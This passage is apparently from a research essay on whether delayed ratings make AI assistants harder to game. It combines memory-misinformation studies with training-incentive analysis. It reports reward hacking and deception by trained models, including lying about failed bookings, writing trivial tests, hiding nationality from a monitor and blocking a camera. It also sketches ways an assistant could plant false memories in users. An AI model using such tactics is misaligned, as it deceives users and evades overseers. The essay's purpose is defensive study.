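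In the standard misinformation experiment, people watch an event. Some of them then receive a false detail about it, usually in a question or a written summary, while a control group doesn't. Everyone then takes a memory test, and the misinformation effect is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 such studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations. This is substantial, but the effect varies a great deal from study to study.

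The experiment has two waits, one between the event and the false account and one after the account. The usual rule is that the account misleads people most when the first wait is long and the second is short.

### A stop sign or a yield sign

The rule is based in large part on *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978). Students saw slides of a red car that turned a corner and knocked down a pedestrian. Half saw the car waiting at a stop sign and half saw it at a yield sign. A questionnaire then mentioned one of the signs in a question about whether another car had overtaken the red one. Twenty minutes later, the students had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. 75% chose correctly when the questionnaire had named the right sign, but only 41% did when it had named the wrong one, which is worse than guessing.

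Loftus and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with 648 students. Apart from a small group tested immediately, students took the test twenty minutes, a day, two days or a week after the slides. Half answered the questionnaire straight after the slides and half just before the test. Of the students who read about the wrong sign, 46% chose correctly if they had read about it early and 31.5% if they had read about it late. Those misled late were also more confident when wrong than when right.

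Moving the questionnaire changes both waits, so this comparison can't show which one matters. Loftus and her coauthors admit in a footnote that it would have been better to vary them separately, but that would have taken nearly three times as many students, and their colleagues were already unhappy about how quickly the experiments were using up the department's volunteers.

For students misled soon after the event, only the wait between the false account and the test varied. They did far worse than chance when tested immediately but about as well as chance after a week, by which time they had apparently forgotten both the real sign and the false one. This is fairly good evidence that a false account loses its influence as the wait before the test gets longer.

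For students misled late, only the wait before the false account varied, and their accuracy fell steadily as it grew. Students who had read nothing about the sign also got worse, from as high as 87% correct at first to chance within two days, so the decline alone doesn't show that older memories are easier to mislead. The misled students started below 50% and had less far to fall. Compared with the students who read nothing, they probably lost more accuracy to the false sign when the memory was fresh.

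The difference between 46% and 31.5% needs the same correction. Students who had read nothing about the sign also did better with an early questionnaire, perhaps because answering questions about the accident refreshed their memory. The test statistic that Loftus and colleagues report implies an advantage of about ten points, which was not statistically significant. If that advantage is real, the timing of the false sign accounts for only about four or five points of the 14.5-point difference.

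The meta-analysis supports this, since the misinformation effect was larger in studies whose control groups remembered the event better. This is partly arithmetic, because misinformation can't reduce the accuracy of people who remember nothing.

Suppose a user would rate failed advice 2 while the failure is fresh, or 4 after a rosy account from the assistant. Six months later, the user has forgotten most of what happened and would rate the advice 3 unprompted, or 4 after the same account. The user may now accept the account more readily, but the gain from gaming has fallen from two points to one. The gamed rating is still 4, so it is no more accurate than before.

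### Noticing the conflict

The usual explanation for the first half of the rule, called discrepancy detection, is that people with a faded memory are less likely to notice a conflict.

Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, tested this explanation by comparing slow and fast readers. They showed 120 students slides of a wallet theft, followed by a written summary that wrongly said the victim's red-haired friend had black hair. When asked whether they had noticed any discrepancies, 12% of the slower readers mentioned the hair, compared with 2% of the faster ones. Slow readers might be more careful people, so the researchers told another 90 students how fast to read. Of those told to read slowly, 11% mentioned the hair, compared with none of those told to read quickly. In a final experiment, students told to read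 slowly were also harder to mislead.

Things other than time can also stop people from noticing a false detail. Nearly nine in ten of the slow readers failed to mention the wrong hair colour, although they had seen the slides only minutes earlier. In another of these experiments, a wait of twenty minutes before the false account made no difference. Tousignant and colleagues thought the wait should have been longer, perhaps two days.

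The wording of a false claim also affects whether people accept it. In an earlier study by Loftus, people were more likely to remember a moustache that didn't exist if a question mentioned it in passing than if the question was about the moustache. An assistant could make a false claim in passing by asking a user which jobs they want to apply for next, now that their new CV is getting such a good response. The user will probably think about the jobs and not question the claim about the CV.

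Stille and colleagues got people to miss the conflict without any delay. They showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and had them mark how far they agreed with statements about it. The experimenters secretly changed three of each person's answers, then asked the person to explain them. People accepted 39% of the changed answers as their own. On a second questionnaire minutes later, 68% of their answers on those points had moved towards the false version, while only 19% of the unaltered answers had changed at all.

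People may have accepted the changes mainly where they were already unsure, so the tampering may not explain the whole difference. They may also have wanted to appear consistent. But the people who objected usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. When they corrected an answer, the new mark was more often closer to the false answer than their original mark had been.

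An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could have a similar effect by telling a user, "Last week you said the exercises were helping." The user would have little reason to doubt this, since software usually keeps better records than people do.

Noticing the conflict may not be enough protection, either. In a 1979 experiment, Loftus found that people weren't misled by a blatantly false detail. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* but couldn't reproduce that result, according to Loftus's (2025) comment on their work.

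People can also reject a false account at first and accept it later. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, interviewed Dutch soldiers about two months after they had returned from Afghanistan. The interviewers described a harmless New Year's Eve missile attack on the base that had never happened, and 213 soldiers said they hadn't experienced it. Seven months later, 26% of those soldiers reported on a questionnaire that they had.

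The study had no control group, and reports of other events also rose by an average of 10% between the two occasions. Some soldiers may also have misunderstood the question. Still, a user who rejects an assistant's excuse today might vaguely remember it as true by the time a rating is due.

### How long a false account lasts

A more recent experiment appears to contradict the idea that waiting makes memory easier to mislead. In *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, Shah and Knott (2023) showed people photographs of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant, and suggested false details, some of them major, such as a large pigeon sitting on a hedge. People tested ten minutes after the suggestion falsely recognised 53% of the major details that the researchers had suggested and 13% of those they hadn't. Among people tested after a week, the figures were 33%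 and 28%, and the difference was no longer significant.

But Shah and Knott always gave the false details about ten minutes after the pictures and varied only the second wait. Their result fits the rule that false accounts work best shortly before a test. It can't show what would have happened if people had first heard about the pigeon after a week.

For minor details, such as the colour of a woman's top, the effect also disappeared within a week for the pictures of the cemetery and the restaurant, but it persisted for the picture of the assault. Shah and Knott suggest that people store false details about upsetting events more firmly. If so, an assistant's misleading account of a message that ended a friendship might stay in the user's memory longer than its misleading account of a dull restaurant. The evidence for this is weak, because only 46 people remained in the analysis and the difference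 between the pictures narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

False memories from a chatbot faded less. In the witness experiment from *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 36.4% of the chatbot group's answers reflected false memories when measured immediately, and 36.8% did a week later. In the control group, which nobody had misled, the share rose from 10.8% to 20.4%, presumably because people were forgetting the film and guessing. The difference between the groups shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4, so about two thirds of the chatbot's influence remained after a week. Its users were also still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

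The chatbot was also instructed to agree with witnesses' answers and reinforce them. When a witness accepted the false detail that the robbers had come by car, it praised the witness's attention to detail and elaborated on what the camera might have recorded. This reinforcement could explain why the false memories lasted, and flattering assistants do something similar. However, the experiment didn't test the effect of agreement separately from that of the other things the chatbot said.

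Loftus and colleagues also describe an older experiment, by Dooling and Christiaansen, that contradicts the rule. Misleading information distorted memory more when it came before the wait than when it came after. The information was the name of a famous person about whom the participants already knew a great deal. Neither team could explain the difference.

Perhaps a famous name gives people a set of expectations that they use to fill in what they have forgotten, much as the study-skills students used their belief that courses work to fill in their past. A false detail such as a yield sign doesn't give people such expectations. If that is right, an assistant might gain more by telling a user early, rather than late, that his failed business was really a valuable apprenticeship. Ratings are overall judgements, so this exception could matter more for them than for memories of traffic signs.

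### Asking for a rating at the start as well

A company that wants a delayed rating could also ask for an immediate one, hoping that giving it would help the user remember the experience. Experiments on early memory tests give this idea mixed support.

In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) showed 132 students an episode of the television series *24*. Some students then took a test on the episode. Everyone read a summary containing false details and took a final test directly afterwards. Students who had taken the early test gave the false details 34% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had not. Thomas and colleagues argue that the early questions drew attention to the details that were false in the summary.

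With another 132 students, they put 48 hours between the summary and the final test. The early test no longer made students more likely to give false details, and those who had taken it answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those who hadn't. The 48-hour wait had weakened the influence of the false account, but the benefit of taking the early test remained.

However, Thomas and colleagues note that Chan and Langley found more false answers after an early test even when the final test came a week later. In the meta-analysis, early testing made no significant difference overall. Giving a thumbs-up also provides much less practice at remembering than answering 33 questions about a film. An immediate rating is still worth collecting because the assistant can't change it later, but a company shouldn't assume that collecting it makes the delayed rating more reliable.

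### From traffic signs to orange juice

Whether a witness saw a yield sign is a question of fact, but a rating is an opinion. Someone could forget every detail of an assistant's advice and still remember accurately that it was useless. Applying these experiments to ratings requires evidence that a later account can also change how good an experience seems in retrospect.

In *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory*, Braun (1999) had people taste orange juice, some of which she had spoiled with salt and vinegar, and then showed some of them an advertisement for the juice. Those who saw the advertisement remembered the juice as tasting better than the others did. Braun argues that the people who saw the advertisement confused its language and imagery with their own memory of drinking the juice.

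The tasting case is much closer to a user rating than the traffic sign case is. The tasters had formed their own impression before a seller with an interest in their opinion tried to influence it. An assistant that describes how well its own advice turned out is in a similar position to the seller.

The experiment closes only part of the gap. A taster judges only whether the juice is pleasant, while a user who rates advice must also decide whether it caused what followed. The taster can't check the juice again after drinking it, but the owner of a washing machine stuck in a doorway can still look at the machine. Braun also calls the confusion "instant", so on her account it doesn't depend on a long wait. Her results support the claim that a later contact can raise a rating, but not that it raises a month-old rating more than a day-old one.

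Research on choices also suggests that opinions can shift in this way. Stille and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants who missed the switch then gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. In later studies, such tricks also affected people's future choices. An assistant that misreports a user's earlier verdict might therefore change the user's opinion as well as their memory of the verdict.

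In one respect, ratings are easier to influence than memories, because the user's memory doesn't have to change. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated the traffic sign experiment online, using a car accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a second session, participants read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, and those who read about the wrong sign again did worse. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when participants were offered four possible answers and bet points on how confident they were. So part of the usual effect seems to come from people who go along with what they have been told.

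A psychologist who studies memory would want to exclude those people, but for a company that collects ratings, they are as much of a problem as the others. A user who knows the advice failed but politely accepts the assistant's version gives the same 4 as a user who has truly forgotten. Warnings might help with both kinds of user, since the meta-analysis found that warning people after they had received misinformation significantly reduced its effect. A company could remind users, before they rate old advice, that the assistant's account of the results may be wrong.

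### The last conversation before the rating

Suppose three users receive the same bad advice, and the assistant later tells each of them that it worked well:

| | Assistant's false account | Rating | Wait before the account | Wait after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | Day 1 | Day 30 | 1 day | 29 days |
| Second user | Day 29 | Day 30 | 29 days | 1 day |
| Third user | Day 89 | Day 120 | 89 days | 31 days |

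The experiments suggest that the false account is most likely to distort the second user's rating, because it is still fresh. The first user has probably forgotten some of it. The third user's memory of the advice has faded most, but that user has also forgotten much of what the assistant said about it. If only the wait before the rating mattered, the third user's rating would be the least reliable and the other two would be equally reliable.

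The evidence that the wait after a misleading account matters is stronger than the evidence that the wait before it does. Shah and Knott varied the later wait alone, and the students whom Loftus and colleagues misled early performed close to chance after a week. No comparable result shows that a false account gains influence as memory fades, once one allows for what people would have forgotten anyway. For false details, the time since the last contact therefore matters more to a delayed rating than the total time elapsed. This may not hold for a remark that changes what the whole episode meant.

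The end of a new conversation is close to the worst time for a company to ask for a delayed rating, because the assistant has just had a chance to influence the user. It would be better to ask when the user opens the app, before the assistant has written anything, or by email after a week without conversations. Such a week wouldn't remove the influence of earlier conversations, as the chatbot's witnesses show, and people who chat every day would never have one. For them, the company could at least record the time since the last conversation and check whether ratings given soon after one are higher.

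Banning the assistant from discussing its old advice would also have a drawback. In the traffic sign experiments, students who read about the correct sign remembered it better than students who read about neither sign. An honest assistant could likewise help a user recall what it had recommended and what went wrong. Showing the user the original question and answer, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues did, would provide much of the same help without new commentary from the assistant.

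## Assistants trained on a rating that comes after many messages

An assistant could raise a late rating by telling the user the day before that its earlier advice had worked well. Training would teach it to do this only if such messages were credited for the rating. Most experiments on gaming reward the assistant after one or two messages, so they reveal little about how it would use a month of later contact with the user. They do show how quickly an assistant can learn to game whatever rating it gets.

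### Lessons from simulated thumbs

In 2024, Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted support for things like drug use or theft and gave a thumbs-up if they got it. The assistant began encouraging these users within a few rounds of training.

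Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. After this training, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. For bookings, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

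One of Williams and colleagues' set-ups had a very short delay. A user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, acted on the reply and then rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers made the harmful choice feel good at first. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would make that choice and be in a better mood when they gave their rating. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

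El and Zou (2025) later found similar trade-offs in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to compete for simulated audiences. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

Simulated users have quirks, though, so some of what an assistant learns from one may work only on the model that played the user. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an assistant trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher training rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but it eventually did worse with a different simulator.

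### Four messages and one rating

Suppose a client owes a freelance photographer £800. In its first message, the assistant drafts a demand for payment. The photographer writes to the assistant again when the client ignores the demand, when the client offers £400, and after accepting the £400. The assistant replies each time, so it has written four messages in total. A week later, the company asks the photographer to rate the original advice.

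In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training makes each message more or less likely in proportion to

credit × (rating − average rating)

If the user gives a 4 and similar conversations average 3, a message with full credit gets a push of +1. A developer who gives full credit to all four messages pushes them all up equally, including any that contained a mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit in language model training, describes the reverse case, in which dozens of correct steps get the same penalty as the one wrong step before them, at turn 3.

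Such accidents average out over many conversations, leaving the average effect that each kind of message has on the rating, however it produces that effect. The table compares this scheme with one that gives credit to message 1 alone and one that ignores the late rating and has someone approve or disapprove of each message when the assistant writes it.

| What the assistant writes | Credit for all four messages | Credit for message 1 alone | Approval of each message |
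|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1: a letter more likely to get the money | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded if the approver can tell |
| Message 1: a false claim that courts award only half, which he still believes at the end | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded if the approver believes it |
| Message 3: how to take the client to court for the rest | Rewarded | No direct reward | Rewarded if the approver can tell |
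| Message 4: a false reminder that he had expected to get nothing | Rewarded | No direct reward | Rewarded if the approver believes it or likes it |

If all four messages get credit for the rating, training can't distinguish between helping the user, deceiving them in a way that lasts until they rate, and reshaping their memory. It reinforces each behavior only according to how much that behavior raises the rating.

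Some ways of sharing credit would favour the last message. *UserRL* (2025) describes one method that treats every turn equally and another, called reward-to-go, that gives each turn the discounted sum of the rewards after it. The *UserRL* environments supply a reward at every turn, but a developer could apply reward-to-go to a single rating at the end. With a discount of 0.9 per message, message 4 would get full credit, message 3 would get 0.9, message 2 would get 0.81 and message 1 would get about 0.73. The last message, where a false account probably works best, would then get more credit than the original advice, which the user is supposed to be rating and which would get the least.

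### How far ahead training looks

Carroll and colleagues give a more general account of when influencing the user pays. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge the assistant, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can change θ, and two ways of scoring the same conversation then come apart:

- **Rated as it happens:** Σ R(step t, judged with θ at step t)
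- **Rated at the end:** Σ R(step t, judged with θ at the end)

If Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, rates each step as it happens, the assistant loses points by converting him and has to earn them back later. If he rates everything at the end, the assistant loses no points for converting him, because by then he no longer objects. Converting him is then the best policy even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues describe rating at the end as giving the assistant carte blanche to influence people.

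Carroll and colleagues explain flattery by the fact that even an ordinary rating of a single answer comes after the answer. A late rating extends the problem to every message sent before it. If the photographer had also rated message 1 straight away, and that rating counted towards the total, any early message that annoyed him would at least have lowered the assistant's total.

Early ratings give only limited protection against an assistant influencing its users if enough later ratings follow. Suppose changing a user's mind causes a one-time loss of C rating points and raises the average rating from then on by g points. Over H ratings, the assistant gains roughly gH − C, so influence raises its total rating once H is greater than C/g. If C is 3 and g is 0.1, that takes just over 30 ratings. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for users with two possible sets of preferences, when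 the assistant can permanently switch them from one to the other. If the switch allows a higher average reward in the long run, every optimal policy includes it once the horizon (how many steps ahead training counts rewards) is long enough.

A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, since an assistant can't learn a ten-message plan if training only counts the next two messages. But a longer horizon can also reveal the downsides of influence. In their clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. Training therefore favours clickbait if it counts only the next click, but not if it also counts later ones.

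The delay could have either effect in the photographer's case. If another freelancer tells him before he rates that courts often award the full amount, the late rating penalizes the false claim in message 1, which an immediate rating would have rewarded. But the delay also gives the assistant three more messages to defend the claim if nobody corrects it.

### Credit for the first message alone

A developer could try to keep the benefit of the later rating by giving all the credit to message 1 and none to the messages in between. The false reminder in message 4 would then get no direct credit, but message 1 can still affect what happens in the later messages.

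In an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google Gemini model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewrite. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In one version, a frozen model made the decision, and the researchers scored each rewrite by the result. Although the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate, the model writing the rewrites learned to hint at nationality through their tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints.

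Giving message 1 all the credit has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant's follow-ups are usually cheerful, and their cheerfulness makes £400 look good to a user who expected nothing. Training on message 1 alone could then teach the assistant to start by lowering expectations, even though the follow-ups received no reward.

An assistant could also learn to use its first message to bring the user back. If people who return for three friendly chats give higher ratings, a first message that invites them back would tend to get a higher rating. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps often use emotionally manipulative messages when people try to leave, and that these messages increase engagement. It is unclear whether the messages came from training or from developers' instructions, so the finding is not evidence that an assistant would learn them from late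 ratings.

Habits could also spread, because the same model writes all four messages. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, harmful behaviour learned in one situation consistently appeared in similar ones, and often in different kinds of conversation. An assistant that learns to deceive in message 1 may therefore deceive in message 4. Honest habits might spread in the same way, if honesty in message 1 leads to higher ratings. Using a separate, untrained model for the follow-ups would stop habits from spreading, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from exploiting that model in message 1, as the loan experiment shows.

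### Approval for each message

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different solution, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

and MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a team of researchers, and can take as much time as necessary, but must not look at what the action led to. The assistant can still learn to plan ahead, as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense.

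In the photographer's case, an overseer would score message 1 by whether the letter looked likely to work. The £400 and his later rating would not affect that score, so the assistant would earn nothing extra by lowering his expectations in message 1 in order to call the result a triumph in message 4. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, under MONA, an assistant choosing an action has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. Under ordinary training, it has an incentive to control them all.

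They compared the methods in three settings:

- **Programming.** A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on the researchers' own tests.
- **Loans.** Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass nationality through the summary in a way that the monitor missed. Under MONA it didn't, and it did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.
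- **A grid game.** The player should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera with another box and score twice. In figures that Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took from the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the player cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

None of these settings has a user who remembers anything or rates advice, so applying the results to late ratings is an inference. The programming task comes closest, because the model's first step shapes the standard the researchers use to judge its second, much as message 1 can shape what the photographer counts as success.

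MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a single message, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy. If the overseer is the user, MONA amounts to collecting an immediate rating for every message, with all the problems of the simulated shop. An expert overseer would probably spot the false claim about courts, but would know less than the photographer about whether the client paid.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues, whose hindsight simulation shows raters what the advice led to. They regard their loan result as a warning against such feedback. For future, far more capable systems, they think it is safer to judge actions by foresight and deal with single-message gaming in other ways. The two experiments are compatible, because the shop assistant sent no messages between the purchase and the rating, so training could not teach it to use later messages to influence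 the rating. If it had been able to send one, the same hindsight feedback might have rewarded both honest product descriptions and misleading follow-ups.

MONA also depends on a good overseer. Heath replaced the ideal approval signal in the grid game with one that a model had learned from examples. The player still didn't cheat, but in the best run it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since that run had 1,536 steps versus about a million in the original. A player that can hardly do the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat.

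Even a good overseer will reject some strategies that would have worked, because it can't see why they would. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

Another option is to reward the whole conversation but subtract a penalty for deception, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes. After the conversation ends, a model judges how deceptive the messages were. This would keep the reward for the court advice in message 3 and could remove it from the false reminder in message 4, if the judge recognised that the reminder was false. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained learned subtler methods when a filter removed the obvious ones, and the same might happen here. The loan experiment is weaker evidence for that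 than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and the model still hid it, so the monitor probably didn't cause the hiding.

### Fewer and noisier ratings

If only message 1 gets credit for the rating, training doesn't directly make useful follow-ups more common. Yet the assistant may have helped the photographer most by explaining, in message 3, how to go to court for the other £400.

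Some good messages, such as clarifying questions, help the user only through the answers that come after them. *CollabLLM* (2025) therefore simulates how the rest of the conversation might go after each possible reply and rewards the reply according to the result. An overseer who approves messages one at a time can also reward a clarifying question, but only if they foresee the benefit.

Late ratings also carry less information, because fewer people give them and other events in the meantime affect them. If individual ratings vary by about one point, a developer comparing two versions of an assistant needs roughly 16/d² ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points. The table below applies this to the invented CV figures from earlier, where the assistant could either improve a CV or just praise it.

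| | Effect on the rating | Ratings needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, rated the same day | 1.0 | 16 |
| Better CV, rated the same day | 0.5 | 64 |
| Praise, rated a month later | 0.4 | 100 |
| Better CV, rated a month later | 0.1 | 1,600 |

Training, like a significance test, involves finding a small effect among large random ones. The month's delay makes both praise and help slower to learn, but it slows help far more, because the number of ratings needed grows with the square of the factor by which an effect shrinks. Help takes four times as many ratings to detect as praise on the first day, and sixteen times as many after a month. If only 37% of users answered, as in the year-long survey of companion chatbot users, the developer would need about 4,300 conversations with each version to notice that one of them wrote better CVs.

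The figures would favour help in a case like the washing machine, where the outcome exposes the false assurance. Noise alone doesn't protect against gaming, because it delays the learning of whichever behaviour has the smaller effect on the rating.

Giving all four messages credit adds more noise, because the training update for each one depends partly on the other three. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a single score for a whole sequence as simple and robust but slow to credit the early steps that mattered most. One remedy is to reward each message partly for what happens right after it. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next reaction, such as approving a proposal or correcting a misunderstanding, and finds that this helps when those reactions are informative. In the photographer's case, it would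 also reintroduce a form of immediate rating, since a soothing message tends to get a pleased reply.

Another remedy, called potential-based shaping, rewards the assistant for progress during the conversation. If Φ estimates how well the conversation is going, the reward for each message is the discounted new value of Φ minus the old one. These rewards cancel when added up over the conversation, so they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. *Position* points out that this helps assign credit but doesn't help specify the right goal. If a false reminder is the best way to raise the late rating, it remains so after shaping, and the assistant may find it sooner.

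### Training on later outcomes

Some recent work avoids the problem by basing the reward on an outcome instead of anyone's opinion of it. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model researches a coming event and estimates its probability. After the event date, the system looks up what happened and calculates the reward. The delay gives the model no new way to cheat, because there is no user to persuade and the estimate is already on record. Few conversations with an assistant have an outcome that is so easy to check.

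Teaching is closer to giving advice. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor by showing its guidance to a simulated student and scoring the student's revised move. Competitive players then rated this tutor's guidance above that of two alternatives for accuracy, teaching quality and fit to the student. Convincing the student that the last lesson was excellent doesn't improve the move, so a developer could give the tutor's follow-up messages credit with less risk of rewarding that kind of persuasion. Other tutors are rewarded based on whether the student's next answer is correct or on the conversation as a whole. But these students are also simulated, and a better move minutes after a lesson doesn't show that a person would still play it a month later.

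A company that works with real people can at least record what happens between messages. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) plans a coaching programme in which twelve decisions a week share one weekly outcome. Among other things, it proposes using measurements taken after each decision to divide the credit. In the photographer's case, the company would record whether the client had replied and how much he had offered after each message. This would make it easier to work out during training what each message achieved, and message 4 couldn't alter the record of what followed message 1.

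Companies with many users tend to look for early signals that predict later behaviour. Meta chose hearts as a signal for its chatbot partly because they predicted return visits. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. They warn that return visits are much harder to model as a reward. Pinterest takes a similar approach in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), combining several signals because no single one captures long-term value.

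This gives training plenty of quick feedback, but the correlation may not hold once the model is trained to increase the signal. Meta's assistant raised its rate of hearts partly by saying goodbye more often, and there is no evidence that goodbyes make people come back. Return visits are also a poor measure of whether an assistant benefits its users, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic model.

*Position* recommends asking consenting users how things turned out, days or weeks later. Developers would use the answers for testing first, and for training only after validating them. One of its suggestions for training is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that end in less regret. This avoids dividing credit among messages, but in effect credits them all. An assistant that talked the photographer out of regretting the lost £400 would do as well in such a comparison as one that got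 the money back.

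## What decides whether waiting makes a rating harder to game

The length of the wait predicts little by itself. Shoppers lowered their rating of the misleading assistant by more than a point within minutes, while graduates' average ratings of their teachers barely changed over several years. It seems to matter more whether people learned the outcome and whether anyone had talked to them about it since.

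Later contact with an assistant doesn't always improve its ratings. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long trial, people at first liked an assistant that sought a relationship with them, but its appeal faded with repeated exposure. Emotional conversations also became less appealing, and their rated helpfulness fell even faster, by 0.28 percentage points per session.

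| Case | Outcome revealed? | Later contact? | Delay | What happened to the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: simulated users with failed bookings | No | No | None | The assistant learned to raise them by lying |
| Liang and colleagues: shoppers with a misleading assistant | Yes | No | Minutes | Fell from 3.74 to 2.65 |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues: chatbot users | Sometimes | Not controlled | About 44 hours | Trust fell in 32 of 71 pairs and rose in 8 |
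| Sharma and colleagues: Claude users who regretted an action | Yes | Usually | Unknown | Well below average |
| Sharma and colleagues: Claude users with a false belief | Rarely | Usually | Unknown | Above average |
| Luettgau and colleagues: one session of personal advice | For some | None arranged | 2–3 weeks | Nobody rated the same advice twice |
| Akbulut and colleagues: relationship advice | Rarely, if at all | Daily | 5 days | Rated usefulness of the assistant rose |
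| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic and neutral assistants | Perhaps for some | Every other day | 3 weeks | The sycophantic assistant kept its lead, but users rated a new conversation each time |
| *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* | Rarely, if at all | Repeated | A month | The appeal of the relationship-seeking assistant faded |
| Overall and Marsh: graduates | Rarely | None known | Years | Course averages barely changed |
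| Conway and Ross: study-skills students | No | None known | Length of the course | Students remembered an improvement that hadn't happened |
| Loftus and colleagues: witnesses to a car accident | Does not apply | One false account | Up to a week | Memory suffered most when the false account came just before the test |

The clearest low ratings came from people who knew things had gone badly: the shoppers and the Claude users who regretted an action. Ratings mostly stayed steady or rose when people didn't learn the outcome. But the rows cover different measures, from trust to memory for a traffic sign, and only the shoppers, the graduates and the people in the small field study rated the same thing twice.

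None of the studies combined a long wait, a visible outcome and an assistant trained to raise the later rating. A simple model can at least show what would matter in that situation.

### A model with invented numbers

Four quantities describe the choice between an immediate rating and a delayed one:

- g is the gaming gain of the immediate rating.
- p is the chance that the user knows the outcome by the time of the delayed rating, in the sense of a revealed outcome.
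- a is the extra gain from influence during the wait, when nothing contradicts the assistant.
- q is the gain the assistant can still get from a user who knows that the advice turned out badly.

A share 1 − p of users never learn the outcome, and gaming raises their ratings by g + a. The other users do learn it, and gaming raises their ratings by only q. On average,

delayed gaming gain = (1 − p)(g + a) + pq

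Waiting makes the rating harder to game if this is less than g. Multiplying out gives g + a − p(a + g − q) < g. If q is below g and a isn't negative, the condition becomes

p > a / (a + g − q)

Suppose that false praise raises an immediate rating by 1 point, that influence during the wait can add 0.5, and that 0.2 points of the gain remain when users know the outcome was bad. Waiting then makes the rating harder to game if the share of users who know the outcome is above a threshold of 0.5/1.3, or about 38%. If 80% know it, gaming raises the delayed rating by an average of 0.46 points, less than half the immediate gain. If only 10% know it, the average gain is 1.37 points.

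Influence over users who know the outcome can matter as much as influence over those who don't. Quadrupling either a (to 2) or q (to 0.8) raises the threshold to 0.71. If q reached 1, users who knew about the failure would be as easy to game as they had been on the first day, and waiting couldn't help. If a were zero, as in the shop, waiting would help however few users learned the outcome.

The earlier CV example showed why we can't judge a rating by its gaming gain alone. Suppose real help raises the rating a user gives by 1 point if they know the outcome and by 0.3 points if they don't. An immediate rating then has an honest gain of 0.3.

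| | Gaming gain | Honest gain | Gaming gain divided by honest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Delayed, p = 0.1 | 1.37 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Delayed, p = 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| Delayed, p = 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

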